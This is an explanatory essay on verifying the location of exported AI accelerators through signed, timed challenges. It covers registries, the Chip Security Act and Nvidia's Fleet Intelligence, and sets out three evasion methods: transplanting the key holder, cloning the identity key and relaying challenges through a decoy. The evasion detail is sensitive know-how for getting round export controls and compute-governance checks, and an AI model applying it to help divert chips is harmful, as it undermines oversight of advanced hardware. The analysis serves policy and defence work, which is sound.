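# Transplanting, cloning and relaying: three ways to separate an AI chip's identity from its computing power

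## How a chip proves its identity, and three ways to break the proof

AI accelerators are the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia designs most of those. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China and some other countries, but export rules apply when a chip is sold, and it can be moved afterwards. Location verification means checking where a chip is once a customer has it. In the leading remote method, the chip uses a secret number to prove which chip it is, and a server at a known place times the reply. This locates whatever holds the secret number, but a dishonest owner can keep the hardware that does the arithmetic somewhere else.

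### Why anyone tracks accelerators

Smuggling is the immediate reason. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Such estimates have a wide margin of error because they extrapolate from the little more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed. Customs records are also consistent with smuggling, though they don't prove it. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports.

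The way chips are made and sold makes them easy to divert. A chip may pass from its designer to a server builder, then a distributor, then a reseller before anyone uses it. Most of the factories are outside the United States, so American officers have few chances to intercept the goods. The research group C4ADS (2026) lists transshipment through Southeast Asia as one of the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China.

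Congress has taken up the idea in the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026 (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The committee's text does not require timed signals. Periodic on-site audits would also count, and the Commerce Department would choose, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critique by a self-described non-lawyer that quotes the bill. In mid-November 2026, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

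The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's own staff told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not comment. Foster has an interest in the answer because he cosponsored the bill, but the engineering evidence supports him. A rudimentary timed check already works on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, and Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is building its own version, due first on its later Blackwell chips. It is less clear what passing the check proves.

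The other reason to track chips is a possible treaty on AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat locating computing hardware as a policy goal in its own right and as a basis for one state to verify that another is not running a large training job. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because many small sites can increasingly train a model together. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical system in which states notify an international organisation of the existence, location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and would require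 any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices) to move into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days.

### The registry, and why a serial number is not enough

All of these plans need a list of chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), outlines a modest one that records a unique identifier such as a serial number, the company that bought the chip, and the place or country of deployment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds the ownership history, the declared end use and every transfer between organisations or across borders. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the record covers each chip from fabrication to destruction and is modelled on nuclear material accountancy.

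The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, would have to build such a registry largely from scratch. Avellar and Grunewald point out that its licence applications and export filings add up shipments over time and do not show which chips are in a given building today. The registry would also have to account for resale. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends that a single body, whether BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, know each chip's intended location even after it has changed hands several times.

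A registry only helps if someone can match its entries to real objects. Serial numbers on labels are weak evidence, since a forger can print the same number twice. This has led to interest in attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and state that a remote party can check. Brass and Aarne compare this to mobile phones. Every phone transmits a unique number when it joins a network, and the network refuses the phone if that number is on a list of stolen handsets. But a phone only reports its number, while an accelerator that attests has to prove that it holds a secret without ever sending it.

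An AI chip proves its identity with a pair of linked numbers. The identity key is a secret number, unique to the device, that the device uses to sign messages. The public key goes to the verifier. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature came from the matching identity key, but can't use it to produce such a signature. The key holder is the part of the hardware that stores the identity key and signs with it. It may be a small block on the compute die (the piece of silicon that does the AI calculations) or a separate security chip nearby, and this difference will matter a good deal later.

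### One check, step by step

For example, an accelerator's registry entry might place it in a data centre near Singapore. A landmark server, which is a trusted machine at a known place in the city, sends challenges and times the replies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the exchange much as Brass and Aarne do. With the registry added, the exchange runs as follows.

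1. The landmark server opens an encrypted connection to the accelerator, sends it a challenge and starts a clock. The challenge is a fresh, unpredictable message.
2. The key holder signs the challenge with the identity key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock, looks up the public key in the registry entry and verifies the signature against it.
4. The server turns the elapsed time into a maximum distance. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the challenge came from at most 200 kilometres away.
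5. The server compares that distance with the declared location. Several landmark servers, each drawing its own circle on the map, can narrow the area.

The proof needs a new challenge each time as well as a signature. If the server always sent the same message, the owner could record one valid answer, replay it from Singapore and ship the accelerator anywhere.

A late reply means that the server cannot rule out a forbidden location. It does not prove that the chip has moved, since congestion or a roundabout route can also cause delays, but for export control the doubt may be reason enough to send an investigator. Brass and Aarne also treat it as suspicious when a chip stops answering. They mention harsher responses too, such as slowing a chip's connections to other chips or disabling it until its owner explains. A chip cannot answer before it is installed, because in its crate it has no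 power or network connection.

None of this is expensive for a major chip company. Brass and Aarne think anti-smuggling checks would need at most several dozen landmark servers worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

### What the verifier infers

Suppose the reply from Singapore is prompt and the signature is good. The server marks the accelerator as present. To get there it has relied on four claims, and it has tested only some of them:

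- only something with the identity key could have produced this signature;
- the identity key exists in one copy, inside the key holder that the manufacturer fitted;
- the reply came back too quickly for the signing to have happened far away;
- the key holder is still joined to the compute die that it left the factory with.

The signature scheme establishes the first claim. The response time limits how far away the key holder can be, and a shorter time limit gives a tighter bound. The exchange does not test whether only one copy of the key exists or whether the key holder is joined to the compute die. Those are facts about hardware that the verifier last saw, if ever, before the sale. At best, the reply shows where the key holder is, and the verifier infers that the compute die is there too.

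The usual vocabulary makes it easy to slide from one to the other without noticing. Brass and Aarne write about locating an "asset", which, according to a footnote, can mean a GPU chip, a graphics card or a whole server. This looseness does no harm to most of their argument, but it matters here because a key that identifies a card or a server may give little information about which chip is doing the calculations. Tee and Happel (2026) are more precise in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, where they require the verifier to know that the response comes from the intended GPU. Otherwise, an adversary can move the real chip and leave a decoy to answer. A decoy in this sense is any device at the declared site that stands in for an accelerator that is elsewhere.

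### Three attacks on one accelerator

Suppose the owner wants the accelerator to work near Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, while the registry still lists it in Singapore. There are three ways to do this, which differ in what travels: a piece of hardware, a string of digits, or only messages.

In transplanting, the owner separates the key holder from the accelerator, installs it in a decoy in the Singapore data centre, and sends the compute die to Shenzhen. When the landmark server sends its challenge, the genuine key holder signs with the genuine identity key, from the declared place and within the expected time. The answer is accurate, but the verifier wrongly believes that the key holder and the compute die are still together. The owner gains only if the key holder still works after the separation and the compute die can run without it. Without its key holder, the accelerator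 in Shenzhen can no longer use that identity to attest to anyone, including a customer who wants proof of what hardware is handling the data.

In cloning, the owner extracts the identity key from the accelerator, copies it into another device in Singapore, and sends the original accelerator to Shenzhen with its key holder still in place. O'Gara and colleagues describe how an owner who can read the key and load it onto another chip able to run the same protocol can station that chip wherever the registry expects an answer. Both devices can now produce equally valid signatures, and the verifier can't tell from a signature which device made it. Policy researchers worry about this failure most, and Scher and Thiergart call protection of the private key the main security issue for on-chip location checks. Their concern is justified because, although the key is hard to extract, once extracted it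 is only information and the owner can easily copy it again.

In relaying, the accelerator is in Shenzhen, complete and unopened, with its key holder still inside. A decoy in Singapore receives the server's challenge, forwards it to Shenzhen for the real key holder to sign, and passes the signature back. The identity is genuine and the key has not been copied, but the chip is in the wrong place. The server may be able to detect this from the delay, because the detour adds at least 26 milliseconds in ordinary fibre. Whether it rejects the reply depends on its slack, the reply time it allows beyond the minimum that the signal needs to travel. Relaying also requires a working connection to Shenzhen at every check, whereas a transplanted key holder or a cloned key can answer from Singapore even if that link is down for a week.

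| Attack | What answers the challenge | Where it stands | Copies of the key afterwards | Was any hardware opened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplanting | The genuine key holder, now in a decoy | Near Singapore | One | Yes, to remove the key holder |
| Cloning | A decoy with a copy of the key | Near Singapore | Two or more | Usually, to read out the key |
| Relaying | The genuine accelerator, through a decoy that forwards messages | Near Shenzhen, with the decoy near Singapore | One | No |

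The "usually" in the row for cloning allows for a flaw in software that leaks the key without anyone touching the silicon.

An owner could also attack the landmark servers, for instance by breaking into one and falsifying its clock. That would corrupt the measurement for every chip the server checks. This is a serious risk for the network's operator, but it does not affect the link between a chip's key and its compute die, and the remedy is ordinary server security.

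### Who is attacking

How much these attacks matter depends on who owns the chip. Brass and Aarne use three classes of adversary from a 2024 report on secure chips by Aarne, Fist and Withers.

Brass and Aarne describe a minimally adversarial owner, such as a US technology company under domestic regulation, as one that spends little on attacks and is very averse to discovery. Basic security measures are enough for this owner. A covertly adversarial owner, such as an international shell company or a firm with suspicious ties to a hostile government, will spend substantial sums but wants to avoid getting caught. Brass and Aarne call for exceptionally secure software or hardware in this case. An openly adversarial owner, such as a rogue state or its intelligence service, will spend very large sums and does not care who finds out. For this owner, they call for provable security.

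Brass and Aarne's summary describes the minimally adversarial class as having low resources, but the class includes US technology companies, which have plenty. A company belongs in this class because it would gain little from cheating and lose a lot if caught, regardless of its skill or money. The same engineers working for a different owner could therefore belong to a different class.

The owner in the running example is most naturally seen as a covert adversary. It is a reseller or front company that bought accelerators for Singapore, runs them near Shenzhen and hopes to buy more next year, so the traces an attack leaves matter to it as much as the attack's price. Transplanting leaves behind an accelerator without the part that holds its key, and a decoy that close inspection would expose. Cloning can leave two devices using the same identity. Relaying delays every reply. An openly adversarial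 owner can ignore these traces as long as the chips keep running.

In every class of attack, the attacker is also the customer, who has physical access to the hardware and as much time as the attack takes. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the work on chip security aimed to protect users from outsiders who wanted their data or control of their machines, whereas here the users themselves may be the attackers. The attestation keys in current Nvidia GPUs belong to a feature called Confidential Computing. Tee and Happel, citing Nvidia's white paper, say that the feature's design does not cover advanced attacks by someone with physical access.

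Treaties don't fit the three classes well, because a state that signs an agreement and then breaks it can have an open adversary's budget and still need to act covertly. Brass and Aarne place the harder cases of treaty verification in the openly adversarial class. Such a state could afford to extract keys in a government laboratory, but it would also have good reason to hide the breach from inspectors. Scher and Thiergart, who take well-resourced states as their main threat, expect attempts at subversion to be covert.

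## Four views of what a tracking system should trust

Most people in this debate accept that a chip can sign a challenge and that a server can time the reply. They disagree about how much a regulator can conclude from a valid signature and a prompt reply, and their answers depend a lot on the kind of chip owner they have in mind. People who work on export controls usually picture a cost-conscious smuggling ring, while people who work on treaties picture a state with its own laboratories. The views overlap, and some people hold more than one. Onni Aarne, for example, has co-written papers supporting two of them.

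### A reply good enough to open an investigation

Brass and Aarne set out the first view in 2024 for IAPS. They compared several ways of locating a chip and judged a timed reply the most promising. Satellite positioning is much more precise, but a GPS receiver calculates its position from whatever signals reach its antenna, and the owner under suspicion controls that antenna. Timing is less precise but harder to fake, because no owner can make a signal travel faster than light. That is often precise enough for export control, since the rules mostly depend on which country a chip is in. They also thought that software alone could add the check to chips in the near future.

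Supporters want the check to help BIS decide where to look, which doesn't require proof that would hold up in court. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, complains in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the agency has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export. BIS is also short of money. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for all of the agency's work in fiscal year 2027, not just chips, and Avellar and Grunewald think even this would leave a gap. A short list of accelerators that answered late or not at all would therefore help the agency a good deal.

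The check should also raise smugglers' costs. At present, a smuggler who gets an accelerator across the border needs to do nothing more to deceive the regulator unless an inspector visits the declared site. With regular timed checks, the smuggler has to keep up a deception for as long as the registry lists the chip. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, told Tavenner that enforcement aims to find and break up large smuggling rings, since stopping all smuggling is impossible. He expects location checks to deter some smuggling but thinks nobody can know how much. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that a check an owner can evade is still useful if evading it costs more than smuggling did before.

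The low cost supports their view. Avellar and Grunewald took their cost estimate from Brass and Aarne's paper, but the IAPS summary of that paper gives a lower figure, under $1 million to set up a scheme and maintain it for several years. The discrepancy hardly matters to the argument, because even $12.5 million a year, the top of Avellar and Grunewald's range for the servers, would buy only about 400 H100s at 2025 prices, a tiny fraction of the number smugglers are thought to bring into China annually.

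On this view, relaying is the main danger. Transplanting takes work on every accelerator, and so does cloning unless a software flaw exposes many keys at once. A reseller with 5,000 accelerators would have to open every one, which is the kind of burden supporters hope to impose. Relaying scales much better, because one decoy and a good line to Shenzhen can forward challenges for all 5,000, and the time limit is the only obstacle. The evasions that Avellar and Grunewald discuss are also attacks on the timing. An owner could lease dark fibre (unused optical cable that a customer runs with its own equipment) to shorten the reply time, send traffic by a roundabout route to blur the chip's position, or take over a landmark server. As remedies, they propose a dense network of landmark servers near high-risk countries and a registry that ties each chip to a declared location.

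They pay less attention to the key. In their plan, the manufacturer stores it in a trusted platform module "or similar solution". Such a module is often a small security chip separate from the processor it serves, so an owner who can detach it has a way to transplant the identity.

### What CSET compared

The September 2026 CSET report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen made the fullest case for timed checks. They judged methods by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They considered five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation included satellite positioning, guesses based on the networks a chip connects to, and timed replies, which they call pings.

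Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that every other method fell short on security, and that some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. Video fails on security because an owner could replace the camera feed with a synthetic one. The verdict on mail-in inspections is more debatable. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar method, in which BIS names a chip at random and gives its owner a day or two to ship it to a nearby American embassy, and rate it as highly effective. They admit that an owner might send a replica with the right serial number, so the disagreement is partly about how well embassy staff could spot one.

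The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what pings and physical inspections would each cost and how many diverted chips each could be expected to detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

That is strong evidence about where a regulator should spend money first. It is weaker evidence about how to catch an owner who has already fooled the ping. If a decoy in Singapore passes the check, repeating the check a thousand times will find nothing, however cheap it is, but a single visit might find something. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen seem to accept this, because they recommend pings with inspections to follow up leads. They also write that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention. They conclude that such a system would cost a feasible but "non-trivial" amount and would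 improve enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive.

They recommend letting companies choose their own methods at first, though BIS could impose one after a trial period. An outside body certified by BIS would run the landmark servers, because a chip designer would have a conflict of interest in checking on its own customers.

*The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, highlights two further details of the CSET work: the size of the network and where the signing should happen. CSET puts the network at 39 to 500 landmark servers. The low end fits Brass and Aarne's guess of several dozen, but the high end is more than ten times as many. Signing in ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure option, while signing in purpose-built hardware is the most secure but does nothing for chips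 already in the field. CSET recommends a compromise, which is to sign in firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip itself. The R Street Institute calls this merely the least bad of the three options. Firmware may still be the right choice for a regulator that wants to cover existing chips soon, but the first view then depends on a key whose protection its own supporters call a compromise.

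### An identity that the owner cannot copy

Tee and Happel start from that key. Adversaries with physical access may be able to extract it, and then the whole protocol fails. In this second view, cloning is the main danger because of the kind of mistake it causes. A congested network makes a compliant chip look suspicious, and an investigator can clear that up. A cloned key hides a violation, because the copy in Singapore gives valid signatures on time every week and BIS sends its few investigators elsewhere. That is worse than having no check, because the regulator now has a reason to believe something false.

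Supporters of the first view can answer that extraction is expensive. This is a fair answer when the attacker is a reseller with a few hundred chips, but it is weaker when the attacker is a state, which can spread the cost of learning a technique over every chip of the same model that it later opens.

One of the two proposed remedies, from Tee and Happel, is to identify the GPU by measuring its silicon instead of relying on a stored key. No two chips of the same model are manufactured exactly alike, so a verifier could record a chip's small peculiarities before it is sold and check for them later. Their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A hardware fingerprint would also help against transplanting if it were taken from the compute die, because soldering the key holder into a decoy doesn't transfer that die's peculiarities.

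The other remedy keeps the key and seals it in a tamper-responding enclosure. Banks have long used devices of this kind to guard the keys behind card payments. A typical one works as follows:

1. The manufacturer wraps the sensitive parts in a fine mesh of conducting tracks and adds sensors for other signs of attack, such as abnormal temperature.
2. A small monitoring circuit, with a battery so that it works even when the device has no mains power, watches the mesh and the sensors.
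3. If someone drills through the mesh or cuts a track, the circuit erases the key.
4. The device can no longer sign, and the next challenge goes unanswered.

This enclosure is meant to destroy the key before an intruder can reach it, so that a break-in causes a visible failure instead of going unnoticed. A seal on a crate only shows afterwards that somebody opened it. James Petrie, Aarne and two co-authors proposed a version for AI hardware in 2025, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. It combines a secure enclosure with an auditable processor that monitors how the accelerator is used.

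If the enclosure surrounds only the key holder, it makes cloning harder, but an owner could still transplant the identity by moving the whole sealed unit to a decoy. An enclosure around both the key holder and the compute die would resist both attacks, but it would have to let out the heat of a processor that draws hundreds of watts, and it would make repairs awkward. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, whose operators physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. That rate is low, but each repair that requires opening an enclosure would need a trusted technician and a new key. A false alarm would have the same result as an attack, leaving an honest customer with an accelerator that cannot prove its identity. These drawbacks are easier to justify in a treaty between states than in a sale to a cloud company.

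Neither remedy deals with relaying. The accelerator in Shenzhen still has its own silicon and an unbroken enclosure, so it can pass a fingerprint test or sign a challenge as well as it could in Singapore. The verifier again has to rely on how long the response takes.

### Which machine gave the answer

A valid signature proves that a genuine key holder signed the challenge. According to the third view, this shows only that a genuine chip exists somewhere, and a verifier needs to know which machine it is in. Relaying is the main danger on this view, because it can pass along a valid signature from a chip in another machine without tampering with that chip.

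The concern is older than AI chip tracking. In 2008 the computer scientist Bryan Parno described a "cuckoo attack", in which malicious software on one computer passes a verifier's questions to a genuine security chip in another computer that the attacker controls, so the user believes the answers describe the machine on the desk. Attestation was never much help with this, since it is usually used to show a remote customer that a processor is genuine and runs the expected software. It often matters little to that customer which of a cloud company's thousand identical machines has signed, but export control depends on knowing which one did.

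People who hold this view therefore want binding, so that the answer depends on one particular compute die or machine. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes one approach, in which systems confirm their neighbours, so that an owner would have to move a whole group together. Suppose the accelerator in Singapore shared a rack with seven others, and each regularly checked that the other seven were close by. If someone took one to Shenzhen, the remaining seven would detect that it was missing.

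Binding a chip to its neighbours makes it harder to divert a few chips from a legitimate data centre, which is a realistic kind of smuggling. It does much less against a front company that never installed the chips in Singapore. All eight accelerators can sit in the same rack near Shenzhen and correctly confirm each other's presence, while a decoy in Singapore relays their responses. Neighbours help establish a chip's location only if the verifier has independent evidence that one of them is there. The binding also has to allow for ordinary maintenance, or every replaced card would look like a theft.

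Supporters of the first view can reasonably reply that a strict time limit already rules out a site as distant as Shenzhen. The third view is stronger when the distances are shorter or the time limit allows more slack.

### The case that the mandates are unready

The fourth view concerns the law more than the cryptography. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reports. Nvidia, in its own slogan against such measures, promised no backdoors, no kill switches and no spyware.

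Mark Dalton raises a serious security concern in the R Street Institute commentary. He argues that a tracking system gives attackers two new targets. The first is the chip's secure enclave, the isolated part that holds the attestation keys and protects customers' data from the rest of the machine. He fears that a network path into the enclave would expose data and undermine the enclave's purpose. The second is the network of landmark servers, which would connect to every tracked chip. An attacker could flood these servers with traffic or mislead them by manipulating delays. Dalton adds that some export-controlled chips have no such enclave.

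The first of these fears looks overstated. Remote parties already check the enclave's signed statements, and ordinary software on the host computer can pass it a challenge and return its signature, so the enclave doesn't need its own network connection. But any new code in that part of the chip may contain flaws that would affect honest customers everywhere. The point about the servers is harder to dismiss, especially given CSET's upper figure of 500.

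Dalton also describes how an owner could evade the check without an attack, by putting smuggled chips where the location estimate is ambiguous. A reply within two milliseconds of a challenge from Hanoi, for instance, could come from Vietnam or from across the Chinese border, less than 200 kilometres away. Of the three attacks, relaying is the closest to what these critics fear, but they mainly fear an outsider who abuses the tracking system itself.

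Other critics doubt that location is the right thing to measure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in May 2025, calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale because chips sit inside devices inside servers, often behind several layers of ownership. A GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties, and a perfect location check would return the same result for both. The US government evidently shares part of this concern. In November 2026 BIS issued rules meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through remote access to data centres in third countries. The rules require a licence for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To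 Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The critics' objection is a good argument against relying on location alone but a weak one against checking location at all, because a chip that has physically gone to China is also beyond the reach of any rule about cloud customers.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, looked at the bill as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* questions whether technical controls inside a chip can replace enforcement by institutions, and objects that the draft did not say what should happen if someone compromises the trusted hardware or fakes its reports. That objection brings the fourth view close to the second and third. A law that relies on attestation ought to specify what a regulator should do if the key is found to have been copied.

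Supporters of the bill have answered the charge about kill switches more fully. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, claims that the bill forbids them, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing. A company could still build one voluntarily, but the bill would not compel the harsher responses Brass and Aarne mention, such as disabling a chip. CAIS Action Fund also makes the economic argument that, without location checks, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions that send buyers to Chinese suppliers and generous exports that feed smuggling.

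### What Nvidia told Foster, and what it has deployed

The account of Representative Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House science committee, bears directly on the word "infeasible". In an interview on 12 November 2026, he said that Nvidia representatives who worked with him on the technical questions never put anything in writing, but that they reacted in discussion with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America notes that this goes further than anything Nvidia has said in public.

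Even taken at face value, the remark settles only whether Nvidia can build the mechanism, and all three attacks work on a mechanism that Nvidia has built correctly. Of the association's three adjectives, "infeasible" now looks wrong, "new" is fair enough, and "untested" depends on which test is meant. Engineers have shown that a GPU can answer a timed challenge, but there is much less public evidence of how well such a system works against an owner who is trying to cheat.

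On 30 November, while Washington was scrutinising its compliance with export controls, Nvidia announced that it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware. Nvidia describes the software as a secure tool with which customers can verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Introduced in 2025, it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the products are still there.

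Fleet Intelligence began as a management tool, and most of its features would be useful to an honest operator. Martin reports that it is free and open source, and that it shows a customer all its GPUs around the world, monitors their health and checks their integrity cryptographically. It estimates location from communication delays and data that the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This puts the first view into practice but differs from CSET's recommendations in two ways. Nvidia runs the servers that measure the delays, whereas CSET wants a certified outside body to run them. Some of the data also comes from machines that the customer administers, which is fine for monitoring health but weak evidence if the customer lies.

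The tool's coverage is also limited. A hundred thousand GPUs is less than a quarter of the number smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years, and a requirement on neoclouds does not apply to a front company that never presents itself as one. Still, some of Nvidia's partners may adopt the tool willingly. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American rules are another hurdle for honest customers, and that his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped get exports approved.

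### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The Chip Security Act has not become law as of early December 2026, but it is close. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last that three export-control bills needed to be added to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The most prominent of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably in the package too, because it was one of three chip bills under consideration for the defence act in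 mid-November. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, and the bill's wording could still differ from the version that the House committee passed in March.

The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and it must allow reliable verification of whether someone has diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". It must also use techniques feasible on the date of enactment. This last condition greatly weakens the industry's objection, because Commerce could not demand something infeasible. Read literally, it also favours the first view, because timed replies and site visits exist today, whereas hardware fingerprints have only been tested on a small scale and no AI accelerator on the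 market comes in a tamper-responding enclosure that covers its compute die.

Rehman complains that the bill requires too little. An earlier version had shorter deadlines. The audits the bill lists need only be "periodic", so an owner with advance notice could rearrange the site before the auditors come.

### What is in dispute

Beneath the politics, the four views give different answers to five questions, and evidence can settle most of them.

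- **Can an owner move the key holder?** The first view assumes that it stays with the compute die. Whether it does depends on where the manufacturer put it, and one with a separate security chip offers an opening that one inside the die does not.
- **Can an owner copy the key, and at what price?** If extraction costs more than a chip is worth and has to start afresh each time, Brass and Aarne's approach will hold against most smugglers. If one success makes the next thousand cheap, Tee and Happel are right to want something other than a stored key.
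- **Can a distant chip answer in time?** Shenzhen is far enough from Singapore for a strict time limit to expose a relay. The answer is less clear for a site just over a border, or for a verifier who allows a lot of slack to avoid accusing honest customers.
- **Can the reply depend on the hardware that does the computing?** Fingerprints and binding are two attempts to make it do so. A method that worked remotely and on existing chips would defeat transplanting, and probably cloning as well.
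- **What does inspection add?** CSET would send inspectors mainly where a ping raises suspicion, but a good clone raises none, which is a reason to visit some sites at random. Visits can fail as well: in the Super Micro case, American prosecutors allege that smugglers put dummy servers in place of the real ones.

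## Transplanting, and where the identity key sits

A transplant passes both the signature check and the timing check because the genuine key holder is still at the declared site in Singapore. Only the compute die has gone to Shenzhen, and neither check verifies where that die is.

Stronger protection against key extraction does not help against transplanting, because a transplant does not require reading the key. A circuit that erased the key when the key holder left its board would help, but only because it ties the key holder to the board.

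Mobile phone networks deliberately use an identity that can move between devices. A SIM card contains a secret key that identifies the subscriber, and the network accepts that subscriber in any handset that holds the card. This suits phone companies because they bill people. Export law restricts hardware, so a regulator who checks a movable key is like one who checks SIM cards to enforce a law about handsets.

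### Four places for the key

Whether the compute die still runs without its key holder depends a good deal on where the manufacturer put the key.

If the key is on the compute die itself, it can't be detached, because it shares one piece of silicon with the circuits that do the arithmetic. Moving the key to Singapore means moving the accelerator there too, which is where the regulator wanted it. The die may also need its security block to start. Some Nvidia GPUs have a block called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how, on these GPUs, the driver waits for the FSP to finish starting and then gives it the location of the next piece of firmware. The FSP checks that firmware's signature and launches it, and that firmware loads the GPU's main control software. A die without a working FSP would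 be useless in Shenzhen. Transplanting therefore defeats its own purpose, and the owner has to clone the key or relay challenges instead.

The key could also be on another die in the same package. The H100's package already combines the compute die with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a designer could add a small security die next to them. To transplant that die, an owner would have to open the package, remove the die without breaking it, and rebuild its connections inside a decoy. The best evidence of how hard this would be comes from research on a related attack. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) judge that opening a modern GPU package to probe its internal connections is technically difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. Removing a die in working order is probably at least as hard, and the compute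 die has to survive too. Whether the compute die would then run depends on the design. Transplanting is therefore possible but costly, especially for a reseller with 5,000 accelerators, because each failure can destroy a whole accelerator.

Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, is a slightly odd case because it has two large compute dies that work as one GPU. In a sample Blackwell attestation in Intel's guide to GPU attestation (2026), each GPU reports a single identifier, so one die's key presumably identifies both. An owner who separated the dies would have at best half an accelerator in each city.

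A separate chip on the accelerator board is much easier to move, and electronics repairers routinely remove and refit comparable parts. It is harder to know whether the compute die will still work without the chip, but Nvidia has sold an older generation that does. A parts shortage led it to offer six GPU models, including a version of the A100, without the external security chip that their boards normally carried, according to its undated customer notice *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*. These versions kept secure boot, which lets a GPU run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but lost three other features, including firmware attestation. Nvidia expected the protection built into the GPU to be enough for most customers.

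So the compute die worked without the separate chip, while at least one kind of attestation did not, which is what an owner planning a transplant would hope for. But Nvidia built those boards to run without the chip, and a board designed around it might not start if the chip were removed. Solving that would take engineering work, though probably much less for each accelerator after the first. Unless the designer has deliberately tied the die to the chip, transplanting is possible and likely to be cheap at scale.

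The host server is the weakest place to keep the identity key. A regulator might rely on the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security component that stores keys and signs statements about the software a machine has started. But the owner can unplug the accelerators with little more than a screwdriver, send them to Shenzhen, and leave the server running in Singapore as the decoy, with its TPM untouched. The accelerators will work just as well in any other compatible server.

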